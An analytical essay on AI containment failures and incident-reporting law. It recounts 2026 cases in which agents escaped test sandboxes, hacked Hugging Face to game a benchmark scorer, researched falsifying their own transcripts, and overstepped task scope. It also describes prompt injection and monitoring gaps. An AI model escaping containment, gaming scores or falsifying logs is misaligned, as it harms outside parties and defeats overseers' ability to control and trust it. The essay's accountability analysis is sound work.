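# Does the lack of precise legal rules on AI containment and incident reporting leave companies unaccountable?

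## What containment and AI incidents are

AI containment means the technical and organisational limits that keep an AI system's actions inside the environment its operator intended. It became a matter of public policy in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said over the summer that their models had escaped from testing environments and hacked real organisations and websites, as Johnson reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). Most of these companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. No US federal law clearly required them to report the incidents, and it is unclear whether the European Union's AI Act required a report of the best-known case, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). Whether the companies therefore escape accountability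 depends partly on what kind of event a containment failure is and which instruments can bind a company.

### Agents and evaluations

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line, whereas a chatbot answers in text and then waits. Ordinary software, usually called scaffolding, gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a request, such as to open a page or run a command, and the software executes it and returns the result. The model then picks the next step, and the cycle repeats until the model treats the task as finished or something stops the run. Larger systems contain several agents, with more software to coordinate them.

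The operator sets the goal, but nobody specifies the steps in advance, and two runs of the same task can go differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran 43 trials of a hacking evaluation with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of them, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A developer that watched only a handful of runs could easily have seen nothing wrong.

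Agents are also widely used outside laboratories. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, as Matias and Zhang note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026). Half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recommends tests for dangerous capabilities as one part of managing risk, according to the think tank IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. Several frontier developers have also published safety frameworks that commit them to applying stated protections if a model reaches a stated level of skill at, for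 example, hacking or helping someone build a biological weapon. A company has to measure the skill to keep that commitment, and the most direct way to find out whether an agent can break into a network is to let it try.

The usual format is a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which the agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network. Two features of these exercises make them riskier than ordinary use. First, testers normally switch off the safeguards that make a released model refuse to help with hacking, because a model that refuses reveals little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this practice as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. Second, testers may want realistic conditions. AISI gave its agents internet access to mirror the tools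 a real attacker would have, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Because a capable model is pursuing an attacker's goal with its refusals turned off, safety has to come largely from the test environment.

### What containment consists of

The basic measure is to isolate the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment separate from the company's own network and from everyone else's. The company can wipe the sandbox after a single use so that nothing carries over to the next run. The safest network setting is no connection. If the task needs one, the operator can draw up an allowlist of addresses the agent may reach, block everything else and route the permitted traffic through a gateway that records it. Permissions limit what the agent can access inside the sandbox. For example, an agent testing a web form does not need the company's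 passwords or the files that make up the model itself.

Containment also includes the operator's instructions to the agent about what the task covers and which systems are off limits. Unlike a blocked network port, an instruction works only as long as the model follows it. After its own incident, AISI (2026) concluded that evaluation environments must prevent harm regardless of whether models behave as expected.

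Monitoring and the ability to stop a run are backups for when other limits fail. Monitoring can happen live or through a later review of records, which helps an investigation but comes too late to stop the run. Monitoring is difficult because there is so much to review. When Anthropic widened its search for past incidents, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, the logs of what its models had done, and the first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told Congress in October 2026 that companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch and restrain their models during tests. A stop mechanism needs a technical switch, and someone must decide beforehand what should trigger it and who may restart the work.

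The 2026 incidents involved different gaps in these limits. In four cases that Anthropic examined, the model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, so the isolation the company was relying on did not exist. AISI, by contrast, had deliberately allowed internet access, and its agent overstepped the scope of the task. Both count as containment failures, a term that should cover any event in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operator intended, whether or not anyone is harmed.

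### Events that look similar

News reports often mix containment failures with three other kinds of event. The first is a cyberattack on the AI company, in which an outsider breaks in to steal customer data or the model itself. Here the AI system is the target. The second is misuse by a customer, who gets a model's help with fraud or hacking. The model has done what its user wanted, so any failure by the company lies in its safeguards against bad requests. The third is manipulation by someone who is neither the company nor its customer. In the most common form, prompt injection, that person plants text in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads the text follows it as an instruction. The agent may well exceed its operator's limits, but it does so because an outsider manipulated it.

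Official categories are only beginning to reflect these differences. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, held a workshop on AI incidents. Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a set of workshop slides by a NIST computer scientist, sorts incidents by the role of the AI, listing it as a victim or target and as a deceiver working for an attacker or a defender. An agent that oversteps its limits without anyone telling it to fits neither role well. The workshop's published findings, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), are broader and list attacks on AI systems alongside harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

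### The federal definitions

On 12 October 2026, Matias and Zhang wrote that no standards existed for AI incidents. Four days later, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of voluntary practices that includes definitions. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI, because the US government now prefers that term.

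One definition of a control incident is an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits, which may be explicit or implicit, must define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. The definition covers development, evaluation and ordinary use, and the actions "may or may not affect an external party". An agent that disables its own monitoring inside a sealed sandbox can therefore cause a control incident without anyone outside the organization noticing.

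In a footnote, the agencies compare this with the older federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers threats to information and information systems and breaches of security policy. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent leaves a test and breaks into another company's server. But a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised operation of physical machinery.

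A control near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The agencies want companies to notice near misses because they can expose weak controls before anything worse happens. Hoefer, in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), adds that a collection of near misses can show investigators what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once.

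Two words in the definition, "significant" and "uninstructed", will cause arguments. The agencies give no threshold for "significant". They say that severity varies with the actions taken and the effect on internal or external systems, and they leave severity scores to future work. "Uninstructed" is hard to apply to hacking tests, because the operator does tell the agent to break into machines. If a configuration error puts a stranger's server within reach and the agent breaks into it, the developer could say that the agent only followed instructions. The text does not fully settle the question, but this is probably still a control incident. Implicit limits count, and any sensible operator of a simulated exercise means the agent to attack only the simulation. The agencies also list the exploitation of a misconfiguration introduced by human error among their examples of control incidents.

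### Three cases

Suppose a company asks an agent to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy fails to load, so the agent finds the real form on a live website and submits it there. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, which Hoefer identifies as a US visa application. Nobody had directed the agent to the live site, and going there broke the limit on the task, even if nobody had stated that limit. The agent did not break into the government's systems, but the agencies' examples also include unauthorised dealings with outside parties. The remaining question is whether the episode was "significant". Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases it disclosed as minimal, and a company less willing to disclose could have cited that as a reason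 not to report. Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like a control incident. That seems right, since an operator would want a human to decide whether to file a form with a government.

Suppose an agent is comparing prices for its user and opens a web page containing a hidden instruction to send the user's saved files to an outside address. The agent sends them. NIST, NSA and CISA treat actions that result from such a prompt injection as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. The theft may still be a cybersecurity incident, and tighter permissions might have prevented it. The words "primary cause" allow for mixed cases, such as an agent that follows a planted instruction to open a file and then, unprompted, goes much further. Classifying those cases requires a full record of what the agent read and did. Usually only the company running the agent has that record,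 so an outside body checking the classification depends on the company's evidence.

The third case is an agent that a monitor stops just before it reaches an outside system. This is often a near miss, as when the agent was probing the network gateway, the gateway held, and the monitor ended the run. But if the agent had already defeated the gateway and the monitor caught it before it connected to anything, a control had already failed. Under the agencies' definition, that is a full incident if it was significant, because the definition doesn't require an effect on an outsider. In its own press release four days later, the NSA (2026) described control incidents less carefully, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that relied on the press release might file the same event as a near miss, or not file it at all, so the joint document's definition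 is the better one to use.

### What can bind a company

For accountability purposes, an incident report is a formal notice to an authority. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), prepared for its May workshop, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. A company's blog post about an incident is neither. Whether a company must send a report depends on the instrument that provides for it.

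A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It binds everyone within its terms, and courts or regulators can penalise a breach. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are statutes, and the last two take effect at the start of 2027. In the United States, a regulation is a rule that an agency writes under powers a statute gives it. It binds as a statute does, but a court can strike it down if the agency exceeded those powers. In the European Union, a regulation is a law, such as the AI Act, that the Union's own legislature adopts and that applies directly in every member state. Official guidance sets out what an agency recommends or how it reads the law. Ignoring guidance does not in itself break the law, but a court may consider the guidance when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. The October practices are guidance, and so is the European Commission's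 statement that "serious incidents" under the AI Act include cybersecurity breaches, which Fischer and Presta point out is not binding. A code of practice is a more detailed set of commitments, often drafted with industry, that companies choose to sign. A statute or regulation can give it legal weight. Under the AI Act, for example, a developer that follows the approved code can use it to show that it meets its duties. A company's own policy binds its staff, and the company can normally rewrite it at will, unless a law or a contract holds the company to what it published.

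A statement can be strongly worded without being legally binding. Hoefer recounts that in October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. But a White House statement does not by itself create a legal duty for a private company, and the practices that the three agencies published the following week were entirely voluntary.

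## What accountability requires, and whether it needs precise rules

A company can break a law without having to answer to anyone for it, and it can face hard questions about conduct that no specific law covers. Distinguishing these situations requires a narrower idea of accountability than the everyday one, which often means little more than behaving well. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of how the European Union's institutions answer for what they do, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliament or an audit office, and Bovens also counts journalists.

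### An actor, a forum and consequences

In an accountability relationship, the actor first tells the forum what it did and, if something went wrong, why. Bovens excludes propaganda and general announcements to the public, because the account has to go to a particular forum and the actor must feel obliged to give it. The forum must then be able to question both the facts and the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

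Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes consequences, arguing that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". The sanction can be informal. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner whom prosecutors accused of nepotism, lost her career and reputation largely through bad publicity. The forum also does not have to impose the sanction itself. An ombudsman usually cannot punish anyone for the mismanagement he or she exposes, but a parliament can read the findings and put pressure on the minister.

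Bovens wrote about public bodies, which hold power that voters and parliaments have delegated to them. AI companies were not delegated power in that way, but the framework still applies to them because a forum does not have to be the actor's superior. A court, for example, can hold people to account without having appointed them.

Holding the organisation responsible also helps with what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. In a containment failure, one engineer may have configured the network, another may have written the agent's instructions, and a manager may have approved a test with the safeguards off. An outsider could spend years working out how much blame each person deserves. Courts and regulators often avoid this by treating the organisation as the actor, and most Western countries accept corporate liability in civil, administrative and even criminal law.

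### Transparency and liability

Suppose a company publishes a frank blog post a week after its agent breaks into a stranger's server. The post provides transparency by explaining what happened, and readers can judge the company and take their business elsewhere. But the company chose what to include, addressed nobody in particular and can ignore follow-up questions. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability, since a forum needs information to work with, but transparency does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine the information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, is similarly cautious, saying that greater transparency "can advance" accountability.

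Liability, meaning legal responsibility to pay compensation or suffer a penalty, often accompanies accountability in a lawsuit, but each can occur without the other. A company may settle a claim and pay the victim without explaining anything. A chief executive may spend a day answering a legislative committee's questions and face no legal penalty. Compensation normally requires that somebody suffered a loss, so a near miss creates no claim even if the company has a great deal to explain.

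### The responsibility gap

Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise. Matthias named the special problem that AI poses here in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among suitable alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by providing a manual that describes how the machine will behave. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw.

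A machine that learns while it operates upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that she misses a meeting and suffers a considerable loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Better engineering would not entirely remove the problem, since a system that learns by trial and error must sometimes err. Matthias considers it unrealistic to give up such machines, and concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them.

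This argument is a weak excuse for a developer whose agent escapes from a test, if the developer knew the agent would behave unpredictably and could have used a stronger sandbox. Nobody told the agent to leave, and perhaps nobody could have foreseen how it would, but the developer controlled how it was built and tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026), written for the consumer group Public Citizen, says that OpenAI chose to build a system with these capabilities, chose the conditions of the test and its objectives, and chose to leave the safeguards off. Matthias leaves room for this reply, conceding in a footnote that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a system without proper warnings.

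Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is in law. Civil law sometimes imposes liability without fault, so a court may not need to find that anyone had control. Santoni de Sio and a co-author (2021) later divided the gap into several problems. For accountability, the important distinction is between deserving blame and owing an explanation. A company that did nothing wrong can still have a duty to tell a regulator what happened. Matthias observes that an autonomous agent works beyond its creator's "observation horizon", so the creator may learn of a fault only much later. That makes blame harder to assign, but it is also a good reason to require monitoring and records.

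### Rules and standards

A lawmaker who wants a company to explain its actions must decide how precisely to define that duty. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule. It sets the requirement in advance, so a court has to decide only how fast the car was going. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, so the court must also decide what speed was reasonable.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares rules and standards by who has to work out what the law means, and when. The lawmaker does the research and argument needed to settle a rule's content once, before anyone acts. A standard takes the lawmaker little work at first, but each company then has to predict how a court will interpret it, and the court has to give it content in every case. People are also more likely to know what a rule requires and act on it, because rules are easier to look up.

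Whether a precise rule is worth writing therefore depends heavily on how often it will be applied. Suppose, with invented figures, that an exact reporting rule costs $2 million to prepare, and that applying it costs the company and the regulator together $10,000 per event. A vague standard costs nothing to prepare but $60,000 per event in legal advice and disputes. The rule recovers its preparation cost after 40 events. The standard is cheaper if there are only five events, at $300,000 against $2.05 million, but the rule is cheaper if there are 400, at $6 million against $24 million.

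For rules to be worthwhile, the events also have to resemble one another. If each of the 40 were different, the lawmaker would need separate provisions for many of them, and most would rarely be used. Standards therefore suit rare and varied events better than rules do. They can become more like rules over time, because companies can learn from earlier court decisions what the words mean. This is slow if few cases reach a judgement.

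Reporting deadlines show how the choice works. Suppose a monitor flags odd network traffic at 9 a.m. on Monday, and an engineer confirms at 3 p.m. on Tuesday that an agent has entered an outside server. If the law requires a report within 72 hours of the company becoming aware of the incident, the report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday if the flag counts as awareness, or at 3 p.m. on Friday if only the confirmation does. The lawmaker could remove even that doubt by defining awareness.

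Now suppose the law requires a report "without undue delay", a phrase from the EU AI Act. The company must judge whether it has a good reason to wait, and a regulator or court may later disagree. This standard can be stricter than the 72-hour rule. If the agent is still inside a hospital's network at noon on Monday, waiting until Thursday would surely be undue delay, although the 72-hour rule would permit it. The standard can also be more lenient. A company that has to search its past records on the scale that Anthropic did could hardly give a full account in three days, and would send an incomplete one to meet a hard deadline.

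Kaplow's reasoning favours a fixed reporting deadline, since every incident raises the question of how long a company may wait. A lawmaker can reduce the drawbacks of a fixed deadline by requiring a report without undue delay and in any case within 72 hours. The threshold for how serious an incident must be to require a report is much harder to set in advance, because containment failures range from a form sent to the wrong website to a break-in at another company, and future ones may resemble neither.

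Precision in a law is useful when it lets a company work out its duty at the time it has to act. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of conduct from whether it supplies that detail before or after people act. A long, technical definition can still leave the important decisions until afterwards. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, criticise California's SB 53 for a similar reason. Part of its definition of a critical safety incident requires several contested conditions, such as deception by the model, to hold at once, and a company often cannot tell whether they do until after the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt.

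### The argument for precise rules

The case for precise rules on containment and reporting has five premises:

1. No law in force clearly required companies to prevent the containment failures of 2026 or to report them.
2. General law, such as the law of negligence, does not fill the gap.
3. Voluntary practice cannot stand in for law.
4. A company that no forum can compel to explain itself, or penalise, is unaccountable.
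5. Precise rules would cure this at an acceptable cost.

Different people defend different parts of the argument. Arnold and Llerena cautiously defend the first premise's claim about reporting, writing that OpenAI "might not be legally required" to disclose the Hugging Face breach. The federal government had not filled this gap by early September, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's framework for overseeing the most powerful models contained no process for public incident reporting. Branch defends the third premise, saying that the industry's new voluntary cybersecurity partnerships, formed in response to the breach, are valuable but "should not be mistaken for public accountability".

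Both pieces recommend more than precise rules. Branch wants standard reporting requirements, independent assessments and a government power to intervene. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to have investigative powers. They also want an agency to be able to refine the reporting duty by regulation, because they think the duty will need to change as governments learn which events matter.

The link between the argument's first and fourth premises is weak, because the first concerns how clear the law is and the fourth concerns what a forum can do. Someone could agree that the reporting laws were unclear and still think OpenAI could be held accountable. A court might read an unclear statute against the company, or the victim might sue under general law. Much of the argument depends on whether the second premise can rule out such possibilities.

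The fourth premise is also too strong. For Bovens, obligations can be informal, as in a press conference, or self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit, and consequences can include a ruined reputation. So a company that feels it has to answer reporters and loses customers over its answers has been accountable to some degree, even if nobody could compel it to speak. Legislatures provide a more formal route. The US Congress can summon witnesses and demand documents without first passing a law on AI incidents, and Branch urged it to hold hearings and obtain OpenAI's incident reports and technical findings. "No forum can compel" is therefore rarely true of a large American company. More often, a forum that has this power doesn't know there is anything to ask about, or chooses not to ask.

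Informal accountability has a serious defect, because the company can usually stop answering when its answers become damaging. Arnold and Llerena also point out that under a voluntary system, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. The fourth premise is more defensible if it says that a company no forum can compel or penalise lacks *legal* accountability, and that any other accountability it has depends heavily on its willingness to take part.

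### An exact rule that nobody checks

Comparing two imaginary countries makes it easier to judge whether precise rules would supply the missing legal accountability. In the first, the law requires developers to tell a named office within 72 hours, on a set form, about any unauthorised connection between a test agent and an outside computer, and it defines every term. But the office has no investigators and cannot demand records or impose fines, and nobody reads the forms.

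An AI agent in this country breaks into a university's server. Its developer files the form on time, with the date and a two-sentence description. A second developer has a similar incident and files nothing. The office treats them identically. Both developers had a clearer obligation than most real laws provide, but no forum questioned them, judged what they did or could impose a consequence. Precise rules are therefore not enough for accountability.

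The rule may still do some good. Some companies obey the law because it is the law, and an employee who wants to report an incident can show a reluctant manager the exact clause. The rule also makes it easier for a newspaper to act as the forum, because the newspaper can say flatly that the second developer broke the law by staying silent, where a vaguer duty would leave room for argument. But this can happen only if someone outside the company finds out about the silence.

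Precise rules can also limit how much a company has to explain. The first developer complied fully but disclosed almost nothing, because the form required so little. Arnold and Llerena make a similar complaint about existing incident-reporting laws, which require little more than the date of the event and a short summary. A company filing such a report does not have to explain how hard the sandbox was to escape or how long the escape went unnoticed.

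### A vague duty and a strong court

The other country has no reporting form and no deadline. Its law requires only that developers take reasonable care to contain their agents and that they tell anyone affected without undue delay. But its courts can order a company to hand over documents and can question its staff under oath.

Here an agent breaks into the same university's server. The developer takes nine days to tell the university, which sues. The judge orders the developer to produce its network settings, the agent's transcript and staff messages from those nine days, and engineers testify. The judge finds that the developer understood the breach by the second day and spent the following week discussing publicity, rules that this was undue delay and awards damages. Every part of Bovens's definition is present even though the statute sets no fixed number of days, so precision is not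 necessary for accountability either.

Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because it rests on detailed legal standards, and he counts precedent among the sources of that detail. After this judgement, other developers know that nine days spent in this way is too long. The lack of a precise rule is a more serious problem for the developer in the first case, which had to meet a requirement that became definite only afterwards. That seems tolerable where the remedy is compensation and the delay was flagrant. It would be much harder to defend if the penalty were prison or a ruinous fine, and courts in many countries are reluctant to punish people under laws too vague to give fair warning.

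*The Concept of Legalization*, an analysis of international agreements by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, distinguishes obligation, precision and delegation. Delegation means giving authority to a third party, for example to interpret and apply the rules. Both imaginary countries impose an obligation. The country with the idle office has precise rules but hardly any working delegation, while the country with the strong court has working delegation but hardly any precision. The company is accountable where a third party can make it answer, which suggests that the argument for precise rules puts too much weight on precision and too little on the powers of the forum.

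But the strong court heard the case only because the university knew about the break-in and knew whom to sue. Suppose instead that the agent copied some files and left no trace the university noticed. The developer finds the episode in its own records, decides, perhaps sincerely, that the university probably was not "affected", and takes no further action. The court has the same powers as before, but no case reaches it. Something milder happened with Hugging Face, which detected its own breach and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, according to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible.

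A strong court cannot make up for a vague reporting duty, because the duty requires a company to come forward when nobody else knows there is anything to report. The company is the first to interpret the law and may be the only one. If the trigger for reporting is vague, even an honest company can persuade itself that it need not report, and a dishonest one has an excuse if someone finds out later. A trigger such as "any unauthorised access to an outside system" leaves much less room for either. To be enforceable, even a precise duty needs a penalty for failing to report and an independent way to discover such failures, such as audits or protection for employees who speak up.

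Precision matters less for containment itself. What counts as adequate isolation depends on the model and the test, and it changes as models become more capable, so an exact technical rule could soon be out of date. A forum with access to the records can judge afterwards whether the precautions were reasonable. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends a similar division of labour, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies have the power to verify their claims. That approach can hold companies accountable without exact containment rules, provided that the public bodies use this power and hear about failures.

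## The containment failures of 2026 and how they came to light

In 2026 outsiders learned of containment failures in several ways. Hugging Face found an intruder in its own systems. Reuters, drawing partly on unnamed OpenAI employees, reported that agents had taken over a wiki. A British government institute described what had gone wrong in its own tests. In other cases the developer itself disclosed the failure, once within a day of working out what had happened and once after a month. The dates matter because any reporting deadline has to start from a specific one, and OpenAI's records show that even the date of discovery can be hard to establish.

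### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents being tested used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, with some safeguards switched off. On 8 July, agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI set out this chronology in a technical report on 26 August.

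Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises the reconstruction by Hugging Face, the victim. It covers about 17,600 separate actions from 9 July to 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

Along the way, the agents exploited an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online. They also stored material in an account belonging to a user of a service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of that account.

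OpenAI did not connect any of this with its own agents until a week after it was over. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer wanting to know whether the intruder had reached its data.

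On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own infrastructure, which agents were by then attacking too. Staff began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its own models were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

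Hugging Face, the victim, revealed the attack, and OpenAI, the developer, identified the attacker. Hugging Face already had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so the connection would probably have come out anyway. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, citing people familiar with the investigation, reports that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI's dates fit that account, because the alert came six days after Hugging Face had cut off access.

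### The alerts before the attack

The apparently prompt one-day gap between discovery and notice depends on treating 19 July as the date of discovery. When the technical report appeared, Axios pointed out in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

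In May, agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another on an internal software service, which gradually became a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the board and reaching the internet without permission. The same day, agents in a separate research workload used credentials that strangers had left exposed to create a repository and run a small application on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July attack.

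On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A second alert, on 5 July, led responders to signs that agents had taken administrator control of the software service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with some fixes and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

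When OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, it had held evidence for 56 days, since the observations of late May, that its agents were exceeding their limits. The first of these alerts came 24 days before the announcement and the second 16 days before. The observations and both alerts preceded the July break-in, so these intervals do not measure a delay in telling Hugging Face about it. Under the NIST, NSA and CISA definition, the takeover that responders found on 5 July would very likely count as a control incident in its own right.

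OpenAI did quickly report the flaw the agents had exploited, telling JFrog, the maker of the software service, on 6 July. Security teams have been reporting flaws in other companies' software for decades, and they know whom to contact. In July 2026 nobody had a comparable routine for reporting what the agents had done with the flaw.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July. It also says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but it is the company's own judgement of what would have happened, and people did receive the alerts of 27 June and 5 July.

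### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, examine part of the episode. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. They worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. They agreed the terms on 29 July and planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 15 August, for two days each time, after they had raised questions about the data and its completeness. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

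The agreement listed seven questions, which covered the models involved, the instructions the agents had received, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration between agents and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark, and they looked for a general way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the agents expecting to find datasets and solutions there. On either account, the agents attacked Hugging Face to improve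 their test scores. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined in anyway.

The finding most relevant to accountability is that agents researched how to falsify, edit or delete their own transcripts, which any outside check depends on. They did this because they wrongly believed the scorer would read the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators assessed contained falsified entries. All the falsifications they found were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators saw no agent succeed in editing a log after the fact, but they could not rule it out.

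The investigators' remit left out a good deal. They did not examine:

- whether the July behaviour belonged to a wider pattern of similar incidents
- how it had arisen in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how far the security compromise extended
- how OpenAI had run its own investigation, and what it planned to change
- the incidents in training in May, and the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure that set off the alert of 19 July

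The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not check it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report and limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

The investigators also had limited evidence. OpenAI had locked away the research model that drove most of the attack, so they could not question it or run experiments on it. They could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They did not receive a fuller set until the third visit, when OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts covering the vast majority of the agents involved. The three investigators could not read all this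 material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that they might not have noticed if those agents had misled them.

Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They write that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have to weigh that risk. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did between 8 and 13 July, but it provides very little evidence of whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care, because the agreed questions mostly did not cover OpenAI's conduct.

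### The German wiki

The incident may have been part of a wider pattern. Wijk and colleagues mention in a footnote that several OpenAI researchers told them the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. In early September, Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year. The agents had also used the site as a base for cheating in tests, according to Calcalist's summary of the original story. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards and said that such incidents called for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

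Journalists brought this case to light, with help from inside the company. Reuters found that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks without disclosing it. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI later denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but the allegation, as Fortune relates it, was about executives. The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI did not dispute that the incident had happened, but confirmed it only after Reuters had published.

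The harm was probably small compared with the intrusion at Hugging Face. But the case matters for incident reporting because it affected a community of wiki editors, who are much less likely than a technology company to have a security team that can trace strange edits to an AI laboratory.

### The Australian Medicare statistics portal

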